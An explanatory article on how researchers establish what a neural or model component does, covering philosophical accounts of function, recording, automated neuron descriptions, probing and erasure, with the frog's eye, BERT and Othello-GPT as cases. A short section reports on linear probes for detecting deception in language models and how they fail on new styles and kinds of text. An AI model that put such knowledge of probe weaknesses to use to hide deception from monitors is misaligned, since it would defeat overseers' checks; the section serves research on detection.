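# How the function of a neural or model component is established: recording, probing, ablation, stimulation and converging evidence

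## What a claim about function says

To state the function of part of a brain or artificial neural network is to say what the part does or what it is for. Neuroscientists make such claims about sense organs, single nerve cells and whole brain regions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, make them about parts of language models and image classifiers. Both groups use much the same experiments. They measure a part's activity, try to decode information from that activity, remove the part, or force it into activity. The word "component" covers any part that either group can study in this way.

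Zoologists say that the ampullae of Lorenzini, jelly-filled canals that open through pores in a shark's skin, detect electric fields. In language model research, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) reported in *Interpretability in the Wild* that certain attention heads in GPT-2 small copy names.

For the shark claim to be true, the organ must respond to electric fields of the strengths a shark meets in the sea, and it must respond to the field itself rather than to a touch or temperature change that happens to come with it. The response must also reach the brain and affect what the shark does. Many readers will also take the claim to mean that sharks have the organ because sensing fields helped their ancestors. A researcher could show that the organ responds to these fields without having any evidence for that evolutionary claim.

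Researchers often make such claims without using the word "function". In *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior*, Allen and Bekoff found that explicit statements of the form "the function of X is Y" were fairly rare in reports of animal experiments. Implicit ones were common, such as the claim that gulls remove white eggshells to protect their young. A label like "name mover head" is also an implicit function claim.

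### Basic terms for brains and networks

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and, when they excite it enough, sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down its own fibre. A neuron's spikes are all much alike, but their timing and frequency vary. The firing rate is the number of spikes per second, which experimenters usually average over a short window or over repeated trials. Many neurons fire steadily without a stimulus, so they can signal by slowing down as well as by speeding up.

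A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model holds a long list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer uses the numbers to compute an update, which it adds to the lists. The running total at each token is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a score (a logit) for every possible next token, and a higher score means a more probable token. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers.

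*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) defines a model component as any part of the network that processes an input signal and outputs a corresponding activation. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a component produces for a particular input, and is the closest equivalent to a biological neuron's firing rate. The smallest components are units, or artificial neurons, which each produce one number. Attention heads are larger components, and GPT-2 small has 12 in every layer. At each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, which determine how much information it takes from each. It then transforms this information and adds the result to the residual stream at the current token. Researchers say that a head "attends to" the positions it takes information from and "writes to" the position where it adds the result.

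An activation *a* is a list of *d* numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space of *d* dimensions. A direction is an arrow of length 1 in that space, given by another list of *d* numbers, *v*. The sum a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_d v_d measures how far *a* points along *v*. A single unit is the special case in which *v* has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. Directions matter because single units often don't match any role that makes sense to a human. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports that many researchers now suspect networks spread what they encode across many units, as almost perpendicular directions.

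The choice of component affects how far a claim reaches. The shark claim is about a kind of organ in a whole group of animals, whereas a claim about one numbered unit in one network may hold only for that network. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to a comparison of networks at different sizes and stages of training in which the broad mechanisms stayed the same but the units involved changed considerably.

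Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues found three heads near the end of the model whose output pushes the prediction directly towards the correct name. They called these "name mover heads", on the hypothesis that each head attends to the correct name and copies whatever it attends to. On average, the correct name received 0.59 of the heads' attention. To test copying, the team calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name, and checked whether that name was among the five top-scoring tokens. It was in more than 95% of samples for each of the three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

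A head that copies whatever it attends to would copy "John" just as readily. A signal from four heads in layers 7 and 8 prevents this. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the signal as mostly concerning the position of the repeated name and turning attention away from that position. "Copies names" is therefore a much narrower claim than "works out who received the drink", and treating the two as equivalent credits three heads with the work of a whole circuit.

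### Causal role and selected function

Philosophers of biology distinguish two senses of "function", and the heart is their stock example for both.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, tied function to a style of explanation. People explain how a system does something complicated by citing simpler things its parts can do and how the parts fit together, as they explain an assembly line by the task at each station. Roughly, the function of a part *x* in a system *s* is to do F, relative to an analysis of how *s* can do G, if *x* can do F in *s* and the analysis adequately explains the ability of *s* to do G partly by citing the ability of *x* to do F. If *x* is the heart, *s* the circulatory system, F pumping, and G the transport of food, oxygen and waste, then the heart's function is to pump. The heart also makes a thumping sound, but the sound plays no part in explaining how blood carries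 oxygen. Function in this sense is the causal role a component now plays in something the whole system does.

For Cummins, a component has a function relative to an analysis of some capacity of the whole system. He imagined an analysis of how the circulatory system produces its characteristic noise, in which the heart supplies the throb. The analysis is true, but he thinks it is hardly worth giving, because the noises of the parts are no simpler than the noise of the whole and no different in kind, and there is almost no organisation to describe. He admits that this makes the difference between pumping and making noise a matter of degree. He adds that if the heart's sound did help to explain some psychological capacity, calling the heart a noise-maker would not even seem odd.

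In the second sense, a thing's function depends on its history. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, dates the modern debate from a 1973 article by the philosopher Larry Wright, who proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, defended a theory from her 1984 book on which an organ's "proper function" is, roughly, whatever its ancestors did that helped to spread the genes responsible for it. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defined a trait's function more briefly as the effect for which natural selection selected it. On this view, the heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping sound, because animals have hearts today as a result of the pumping of earlier hearts, and the thumping did not help those animals reproduce.

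The heart is a popular example but a poor one for showing the difference, because its function is pumping on both accounts. Millikan has better cases. A heart too diseased to pump has lost its causal role, since Cummins requires that the part be able to do the thing, but it keeps its selected function, which is why a doctor can say it is malfunctioning. Clouds have a causal role in the water cycle, making rain, but no purpose. Her most awkward case is a molecule-for-molecule double of a living person that forms by pure chance. Its heart pumps as well as anyone's, but on her theory it has no proper function because it has no history. She accepts this, arguing that such a heart would be like fool's gold and that nothing remotely so complex has ever arisen without the right sort of past.

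Cummins thought it a mistake to explain the presence of a natural organ by its function, because the pumping of this heart did not bring this heart into existence. Millikan's appeal to earlier hearts greatly weakens that objection, but it makes selected function a claim about the past, which nobody can settle by examining one heart. There is also a dispute over which notion physiologists use. *Functional analysis and the species design* (Neander, 2017) argues that they combine a minimal notion of function with a notion of normal, proper function, and that neither is the one Cummins originally defined. Allen and Bekoff hold that biology can use both the historical notion and Cummins's. Accepting both seems sensible for anyone reading experiments, provided that each claim comes with a note of which sense its author means.

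In an artificial network, training takes the place of natural selection. It adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly components affect one another, to reduce errors on the training data. A component's selected function would be the effect that led training to keep it. The parallel is loose because an attention head is not a copy of earlier heads that did well. However, Millikan meant her definition to cover learned behaviour and artefacts too.

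The two senses of function, what a part does and why it is there, can differ in networks as they do in bodies. Biderman and colleagues recount how units that activate for only one output class looked like promising detectors until later studies found that they harm the trained network's performance and are left over from an early stage of training. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found two heads that attend to names much as the name movers do but write against those names, which lowers the score of the correct answer. The team measured this causal role in the task, but it is far less clear why training kept the heads. The team only speculates that hedging spares the model heavy penalties when it is wrong.

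### Function and content

Some components have content as well as a function, meaning that their states are about something and can be correct or mistaken. A heart has a function but no content. Suppose a shark bites a corroding cable because its electric sense responded to the current. The organ's state was correct if it meant "electric field here" but mistaken if it meant "prey here". On either reading, the organ played the same causal role by turning the field into nerve signals that guided the bite.

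In interpretability, the word "feature" blurs this distinction. Williams and colleagues note that researchers use it both for something inside the model, such as a unit or a direction, and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle and what it represents the content. Which contents a model represents is a separate research question from which vehicles carry them.

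Content and function are linked. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, whose work Williams and colleagues discuss, argue that a state is a belief only if it carries information and the system uses it in a way that suits its content. Millikan bases her whole account of content on proper function. But a researcher could know exactly what a head copies, and from where, without settling whether its output is about a person called Mary, the word "Mary", or which token should come next. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that even questions about function need not have a single right answer.

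### Necessary and sufficient for a behaviour

Experiments on function usually test whether a component is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. A component is necessary, under stated conditions, if the behaviour fails whenever the component is disabled. It is sufficient, under stated conditions, if activity in the component produces the behaviour even when the usual cause is missing. The conditions must be stated because no component is sufficient alone. A neuron, for example, cannot move a limb without nerve and muscle. Interpretability researchers also call a set of components sufficient when it can do the task with the rest of the network disabled. This is close to what Wang and colleagues call faithfulness, a test of whether a circuit performs the task as well as the whole model.

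A component can have a function without being necessary. Cummins pointed out that hearts are not strictly necessary for circulation, because artificial pumps can circulate blood. Hearts are arguably necessary in normal circumstances, but the left kidney is not. Its function is to remove waste from the blood, and a person with a healthy right kidney can do without it. If scientists had known only of left kidneys, Cummins remarks, a theory that equated function with necessity would make everything they said about the organ's function false. He adds that the brain duplicates some mechanisms across its two hemispheres, and that people can often say what such a mechanism does without any idea of when it would be indispensable.

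A component can also be necessary for a function without performing it. If a surgeon clamps the artery that feeds the visual areas of the brain, sight fails, but this doesn't show that the artery detects edges.

Both notions also depend on how the behaviour is measured. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on over 100,000 examples of the sentences about Mary and John. It scored the right name above the other name 99.3% of the time, and gave the right name an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the same model's accuracy at about 80%, presumably because it also counts the model as failing when a third word ranks first. A head could be necessary for success on one of these measures and not on another.

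### A network of three units

In a brain or a language model nobody has the full answer to compare a method's results with. In a network of three units the answer is there from the start. Let the input *x* be 1 when a stripe is present and 0 when there is none, each half the time. The wiring is:

- A = x
- B = x
- C = x × (1 − A)
- output y = A + C

Unit A feeds both the output and unit C. Unit B takes the same value as A but connects to nothing. Unit C is a backup that fires only when a stripe is present and A is silent. When the network runs normally, A equals *x*, so C equals x × (1 − x), which is 0 whether *x* is 0 or 1.

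| Stripe | x | A | B | C | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A's causal role is to carry information about the stripe to the output, and B has no causal role there. C's role depends, as Cummins would expect, on which capacity needs explaining. C contributes nothing to indicating the stripe when the network runs normally, but it would let the network continue to indicate the stripe if A failed. GPT-2 small has similar heads, which take over copying names only when the regular name movers are disabled. None of the three units has a selected function until somebody supplies a history, for instance that an engineer added C as a spare.

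An experimenter normally has no wiring diagram. Each method will have its turn on these three units as though the wiring were hidden.

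## Recording: what makes a component respond

Recording is usually the first experiment on a component. The experimenter varies the input, measures the component's activity each time and looks for whatever drives it most. The result is a response profile, which shows which inputs raise the component's activity, which lower it and which have no effect.

Finding the stimulus that produces the strongest response doesn't show which feature of the stimulus causes it. If a nerve cell fires when a black disc moves past the eye, the cause could be the disc's darkness, size, curved edge or movement. The experimenter has to change these one at a time to find out which of them affects the cell's firing.

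### Fibres in the frog's optic nerve

*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reports recordings from the fibres that carry signals from a frog's eye to its brain. The physiologist H. K. Hartline had already used small spots of light to identify three types of fibre. Some fired when the spot appeared, some when it disappeared, and some at both moments. Lettvin and colleagues thought such findings might be true and still misleading, since a frog does not hunt spots of light. It will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move, but it will leap at any insect-sized object that moves like an insect.

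They recorded from single fibres while the frog lay on a cork platform under a moist cloth, a position in which frogs keep still. A grey metal hemisphere, 14 inches across, faced one eye. They attached objects to small magnets and moved them over the hemisphere's inner surface with a larger magnet on the outside. They gave sizes in degrees of visual angle (the full moon is about half a degree wide). They sorted nearly all the fibres into four classes. A fibre's receptive field is the area in which a stimulus affects it.

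| Fibre class | What drives it | What does not | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | A sharp edge that enters the field, even after it stops | Switching the general lighting on or off | About 2° |
| Convexity | A small dark object, or the corner of a large one | Straight edges; changes in general lighting | About 7° in one example |
| Moving edge | Any visible edge that is moving | An edge that stays still | About 12° |
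| Dimming | A fall in the light | A rise in the light, which silences it | About 15° |

A small further group measured how dark it was over a wide area.

The convexity fibres interested the team most. A fibre with a 7° receptive field did not respond when a dark square 8° wide crossed the field with a straight edge in front, but it responded well when a corner led. A pattern of dots moving together had little effect, but if one dot moved differently from the others, the fibre responded as if that dot were alone. The team waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's eye view, in front of the eye and got no response. When they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, the response was excellent. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, the response disappeared.

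Lettvin and colleagues wrote that they were tempted by these results to call the fibres "bug perceivers", and asked whether anyone could better describe a system for detecting a bug within reach. The recordings show only that a fibre fires most strongly in response to a small dark object that enters its field, stops and then moves intermittently. Calling the fibre a "bug perceiver" adds that the frog uses the signal to find insects, and perhaps also that the signal means "bug".

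They had some evidence for the claim about use. The fibres end in one layer of the tectum, the main visual area of the frog's midbrain, where they form an orderly map of the retina, so the signals reach the brain. The stimuli that excite the fibres also resemble the things frogs eat. But the experiments did not test whether frogs use these signals to catch prey. The fibres also responded to the corner of a large square, so the description "small or pointed dark thing moving against its background" fits the recordings at least as well as "bug". Researchers studying the toad's tectum and the shark's ampullae added tests of behaviour to recordings like these.

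The team's stated rule was to name each fibre after the quality that excites it most. This is convenient, but it makes the name depend on which qualities the experimenter thought to try. In a follow-up note, *Two Remarks on the Visual System of the Frog*, the same four researchers wrote that their account was incomplete because it left out colour and shading. Experimenters also cannot try everything. The researchers pointed out that studying curvature alone would require testing every arrangement of three spots, moving in many different ways.

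### The inputs that activate a unit most

Recording is much easier in an artificial network, because a researcher can read every activation exactly and run hundreds of thousands of inputs. Researchers usually pass a large collection of texts or images through the network, sort them by how strongly each activates a chosen unit, and examine the top examples. If these have something in common, the researchers name the unit after it, much as Lettvin and colleagues named their fibres.

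Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning about this method in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of the language model Google introduced in 2018. They took more than 620,000 sentences from four datasets and recorded the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer produced for each sentence. When they sorted questions from Quora by the activation of unit 221, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In a set of novels, they described someone taking an object out of a bag or pocket. Each list on its own would have seemed to support a confident label for the unit, but the labels would have been different.

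The team then checked how common this was. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained the sentences that activated a unit most or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets but only 14% of the random sets. So the patterns were mostly real, but they changed with the data, and the average unit had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

 

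Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions in BERT's activation space. A theme among a unit's top examples was therefore not evidence that training had given that unit a particular role. Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the far end of almost any direction is likely to hold a cluster of similar ones, and that each dataset occupies its own region of the space. Some annotators were also much more likely than others to see patterns.

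A few relationships between units and words held in all four datasets. The team divided each unit's activations into five bands and counted how often common words appeared in each. Within a single dataset, the count rose or fell steadily from band to band for 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs. It did so in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, still far more than chance would produce. BERT's units carried some general information, but looking at a unit's ten top sentences was a poor way to find it.

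### Descriptions written by language models

Nobody can read top examples by hand for every unit in a large model. OpenAI researchers automated the work in 2023. As *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) recounts, they had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, each from its five top excerpts. A language model then read only the description and predicted the neuron's activation on each token, a test known as simulation. The score is the correlation between the actual activations *a* and the predicted ones *p*:

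r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

Here ā and p̄ are averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means no linear relationship. About 1,000 of the neurons, or 0.33%, had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more.

Most recent work describes the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of single neurons. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries, called features, in a large dictionary of directions.

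The choice of score matters a lot. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes a hypothetical unit that activates only for pets and tests it on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of activating pictures that fit the description. Precision is the share of fitting pictures that activate the unit. Overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

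| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Many studies show people only the top examples and ask whether the description fits them. This measures recall alone, so the description "animal" gets a perfect score even if the component responds only to some animals. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures to see whether the score changed when they made a correct description much too narrow or much too broad. Only five passed, including overlap and correlation across all inputs. Correlation on a mixture of top and random examples, which OpenAI had used, failed.

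Scores can be low when people judge descriptions against the whole range of activity. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, reports such a test on 200 units in two image classifiers. Average correlations for five description methods ranged from 0.12 to 0.19. The two methods using large language models scored about 0.12, no better than simpler ones. The team suspects that these methods focus on the strongest activations and produce descriptions too specific for the weaker ones. One remedy is to also show the describing model weaker examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activation range, and has a second model test the description on separate articles.

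SAE features in language models score higher on average, but an individual feature's score can change a lot from one random draw of examples to another. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured average simulation scores between 0.57 and 0.71 for a small model, Pythia-160M, depending on the text collection. They also used detection, in which a language model judges whether a passage activates the feature. Detection scores averaged 0.66 to 0.69, where guessing gives 0.5. On simulation, the ten best features on one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another draw from the same texts, so a high score from a single draw is weak evidence about a feature.

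A score can also be high for reasons unrelated to the description. In a test called fuzzing, a language model reads a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored tests for 500 GPT-2 small features and found that in most of the activating passages, the token with the strongest activation was exactly in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. The stored files did not include the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them, and the gap shrinks under other assumptions about where they were. There is also no evidence that the language models used this shortcut. They rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer.

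Chen then built a fairer test from passages cut at random points. Jev, a commercial model, scored an average simulation correlation of 0.331 over 49 features when given the right descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. The descriptions therefore carry information, but much less than the best published scores suggest. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes leaving out descriptions and judging directly whether a feature's activating examples belong together.

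### What a response profile leaves open

Recording can show that an input causes a component's activity, because the experimenter chooses the input. It can also refute a claim about function, as it would if a shark's ampullae did not respond to the electric fields found in the sea. Recording does not measure the effect of the component's activity on anything else.

For example, when an experimenter shows the three-unit network from the previous section pictures with and without a stripe, A and B switch on for the stripe while C stays at 0.

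"Responds to stripes" describes A perfectly, with a correlation of 1. But if all the striped pictures happened to show zebras, "responds to zebras" would also score 1, and separating the two descriptions would take a new picture, such as one of a striped shirt, rather than more analysis of the old ones. The frog's convexity fibres show how much the choice of stimuli can hide. They ignore changes in general lighting, barely respond to objects lighter than the background, and match none of the three types that Hartline found with spots of light.

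B has exactly the same profile as A, so any description of A fits B equally well. But B connects to nothing, so the output would be the same without it. Neuroscientists have had the same problem with neurons that respond during a task but aren't needed for it. Some researchers now describe units in language models by their effect on the output as well as by what activates them.

A clear response also need not come from learning. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of trained language models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the results and had a language model describe the features. In many settings, especially with larger models, the fuzzing scores were close to those for the trained models. The features of the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens,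 a pattern that is easy to describe. Such a feature has a response profile but no selected function, because training did not shape the network that produced it.

C looks idle because its activity never varies. It therefore has no top examples, and its correlation with any description is undefined. Automated studies tend to exclude such units, and both van der Ben and colleagues and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* sampled only active features. A unit may be silent because nobody has tried the right input, as a convexity fibre would be if the experimenter only switched the lights on and off. In other cases, the silence itself carries information. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, note that scores based on activations mostly overlook neurons that encode something by becoming more negative.

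Neither explanation applies to C, which is silent whether or not a picture has a stripe. C is A's backup, so it fires only if A fails, and no picture can make A fail.

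## Probing: what can be read out of a component

Probing starts from a property, such as whether a word is a noun, rather than from the inputs that activate a component most strongly. The researcher tests whether the component's activity is enough to predict that property. Because information about the property may be spread over many units, the researcher trains a small classifier or regression, called a probe, to combine their activity.

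### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, set out the standard version. Let *h* be the list of activations that a layer produces for one input. The probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here *W* is a table of weights with one row for each possible answer, and *b* holds one constant per answer. Each answer's score is a weighted sum of the activations plus its constant, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With only two possible answers, the probe needs only a single direction *w* in activation space and a single constant *b*, and it outputs "yes" when w·h + b is above zero.

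To train the probe, the researcher runs the model on labelled examples, stores the activations, and adjusts *W* and *b* to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on examples held out from training, because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training set. Held-out accuracy measures how well a weighted sum of the activations predicts the property in new examples of the same kind. This accuracy is hard to interpret without comparing it to the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

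In the three-unit network, a probe on unit A with weight 1 and constant −0.5 scores +0.5 when there is a stripe and −0.5 when there isn't, so its accuracy is 100%. The same probe does equally well on B. C is always 0, so a probe on C gives every picture the same answer and is right half the time, which is chance. A probe on A and B together can be 100% accurate with all its weight on A, all on B or split between them, so its weights don't show that only A feeds the output.

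A probe's accuracy reflects how easily the probe can use the information in a layer, not how much information the layer contains. Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the category of each picture. The probe's error fell almost steadily from 99% on the raw image to 31% near the end of the network. A layer cannot contain more information about the picture than the layer it was computed from, so the error fell because the format became easier to use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw code. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph lets a person spot the lion quickly.

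### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe might learn the task itself instead of reading out an answer the model has already computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this using ELMo, a language model from 2018. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random and kept it fixed, so "dog" might be labelled a past-tense verb in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

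| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The nonlinear probes pass the activations through an extra layer of units before predicting a label. With 1,000 of these units, the probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and over 21 points higher on the meaningless one, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%.

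Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear part-of-speech probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe guess their part of speech even if that layer doesn't represent it any better.

This control can mislead, because the activations may contain the information needed to learn even random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, although the study's other tests indicated the opposite. In the three-unit network, A's value completely identifies the input, so a probe can learn any labels for the two inputs, and selectivity is zero even though A carries information about the stripe.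 *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how briefly the labels can be described with the help of the activations, including the length of the probe's own description.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when copied into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. Probes were scored by AUROC, the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher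 than the control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is what some simple part of the input already predicts, and a ceiling, which is the most that the whole input could predict:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies. On a new kind of data, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling on the original data and 82% on the new data, so the score fell because the new data contained less to find rather than because the model's representation had got worse. Garg also re-examined four influential claims about what language models represent, and reports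 that the input text alone largely explains some of them.

### Probes on new kinds of text

Held-out examples usually come from the same dataset as the training examples, but researchers want probes that detect deception in situations that no dataset covers yet.

A probe that scores perfectly on a new topic may still not be detecting dishonesty. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on honest and false answers about one subject, such as geography, and tested on another, such as history. It scored 1.000 on every pairing of geography, science and history. However, the lies on all three subjects came from the same prompt template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

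Kumar (2026) found in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* that probes scoring above 0.96 on clean tests became very unreliable when the text changed. Training on varied writing styles restored the average score to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles not used in training. This is good evidence that narrow training data caused much of the failure, but generalizing to a new style is easier than generalizing to a new kind of deception.

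Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, doubt that one probe can detect every type of deception. Their best single probe improved the score by 0.032, while choosing a separate probe for each type could have improved it by 0.108. They calculated the larger figure after seeing the results, though tests on synthetic data suggested that it is achievable when the type is known in advance. The choice of prompts used to create the training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that probes transferred better between datasets when, instead of the raw activations, they used only a few directions along which a model's activations differ between harmless and harmful personas.

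Sparse autoencoder features are an obvious alternative to probes, because an autoencoder learns its directions without labels and from a much wider range of text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) compared the two methods at detecting whether a question is answerable. The researchers retrained an ordinary probe on ten different splits of the same data, and its accuracy on other datasets varied widely. Some autoencoder features transferred well, but someone still has to find them. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) also argues that both linear probes and sparse autoencoders fail on new combinations of familiar properties (compositional generalisation).

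### Amnesic probing

Even a probe that transfers perfectly may read something the model never uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by erasing that property from its activations and measuring how well it still predicted words.

They erased it by projection. Suppose a probe finds the property along a direction *v* of length 1. Subtracting the part of the activation that lies along *v* gives

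h′ = h − (h·v)v

All activations now have the value 0 along *v*, so that probe no longer works. Another probe may still find the property along a different direction, as it would in B if an experimenter erased the stripe from A. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on what was left, removed its directions too, and repeated until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

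BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any erasure, in a version of the task where it could see the word in question.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Words correct after erasing the property (%) | Words correct after random erasure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
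| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Part of speech gives the clearest positive result. Erasing it lowered the score by 32 points, while random erasure lowered it by less than 5. With part of speech erased, BERT replaced words such as "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". The results for grammatical relations are harder to interpret, because erasing those relations meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions did nearly as much damage.

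Probes easily detected the starts and ends of phrases, but erasing this information did no harm. Across the six properties tested, including a finer-grained version of part of speech, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from erasure (0.085), although six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well. The phrase result also depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word so that BERT had to infer it from context, erasing phrase-boundary information lowered accuracy by about a point, slightly more than random erasure did.

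The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and it can also remove correlated properties. It is still much better than removing a single direction, which *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) describes as a default step in probing studies. Jiang studied small sequence models on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After one direction was removed, a newly trained probe scored within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs, so the information was still there. Some of those removals barely affected the model, which made the property look unused. Full erasure reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, compared with under 3% for random directions.

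### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to follow a probe with an intervention. It trained a small, eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. The model received only the list of squares played, not the board or the rules. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, and trapped discs change colour, so whether a move is legal depends on the colours of the discs already on the board.

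The model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games could not explain this, because a copy trained without one of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of 0.02% on games it had never seen. Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, little better than probes of an untrained copy. A nonlinear probe reduced the error to 1.7%.

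*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) objects, however, that a nonlinear probe might work out the board from the list of moves, as a program can. The intervention by Li and colleagues partly answers this objection. They chose a disc and adjusted the model's activations in small steps until the probe's output changed to the opposite colour. They repeated this through the later layers, because changing one layer left information about the old board for the next layers to use. Then they counted the model's errors on the altered board, both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The average was 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the model was not just recalling positions from its training.

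Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that a linear probe was enough when they labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0 |
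| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

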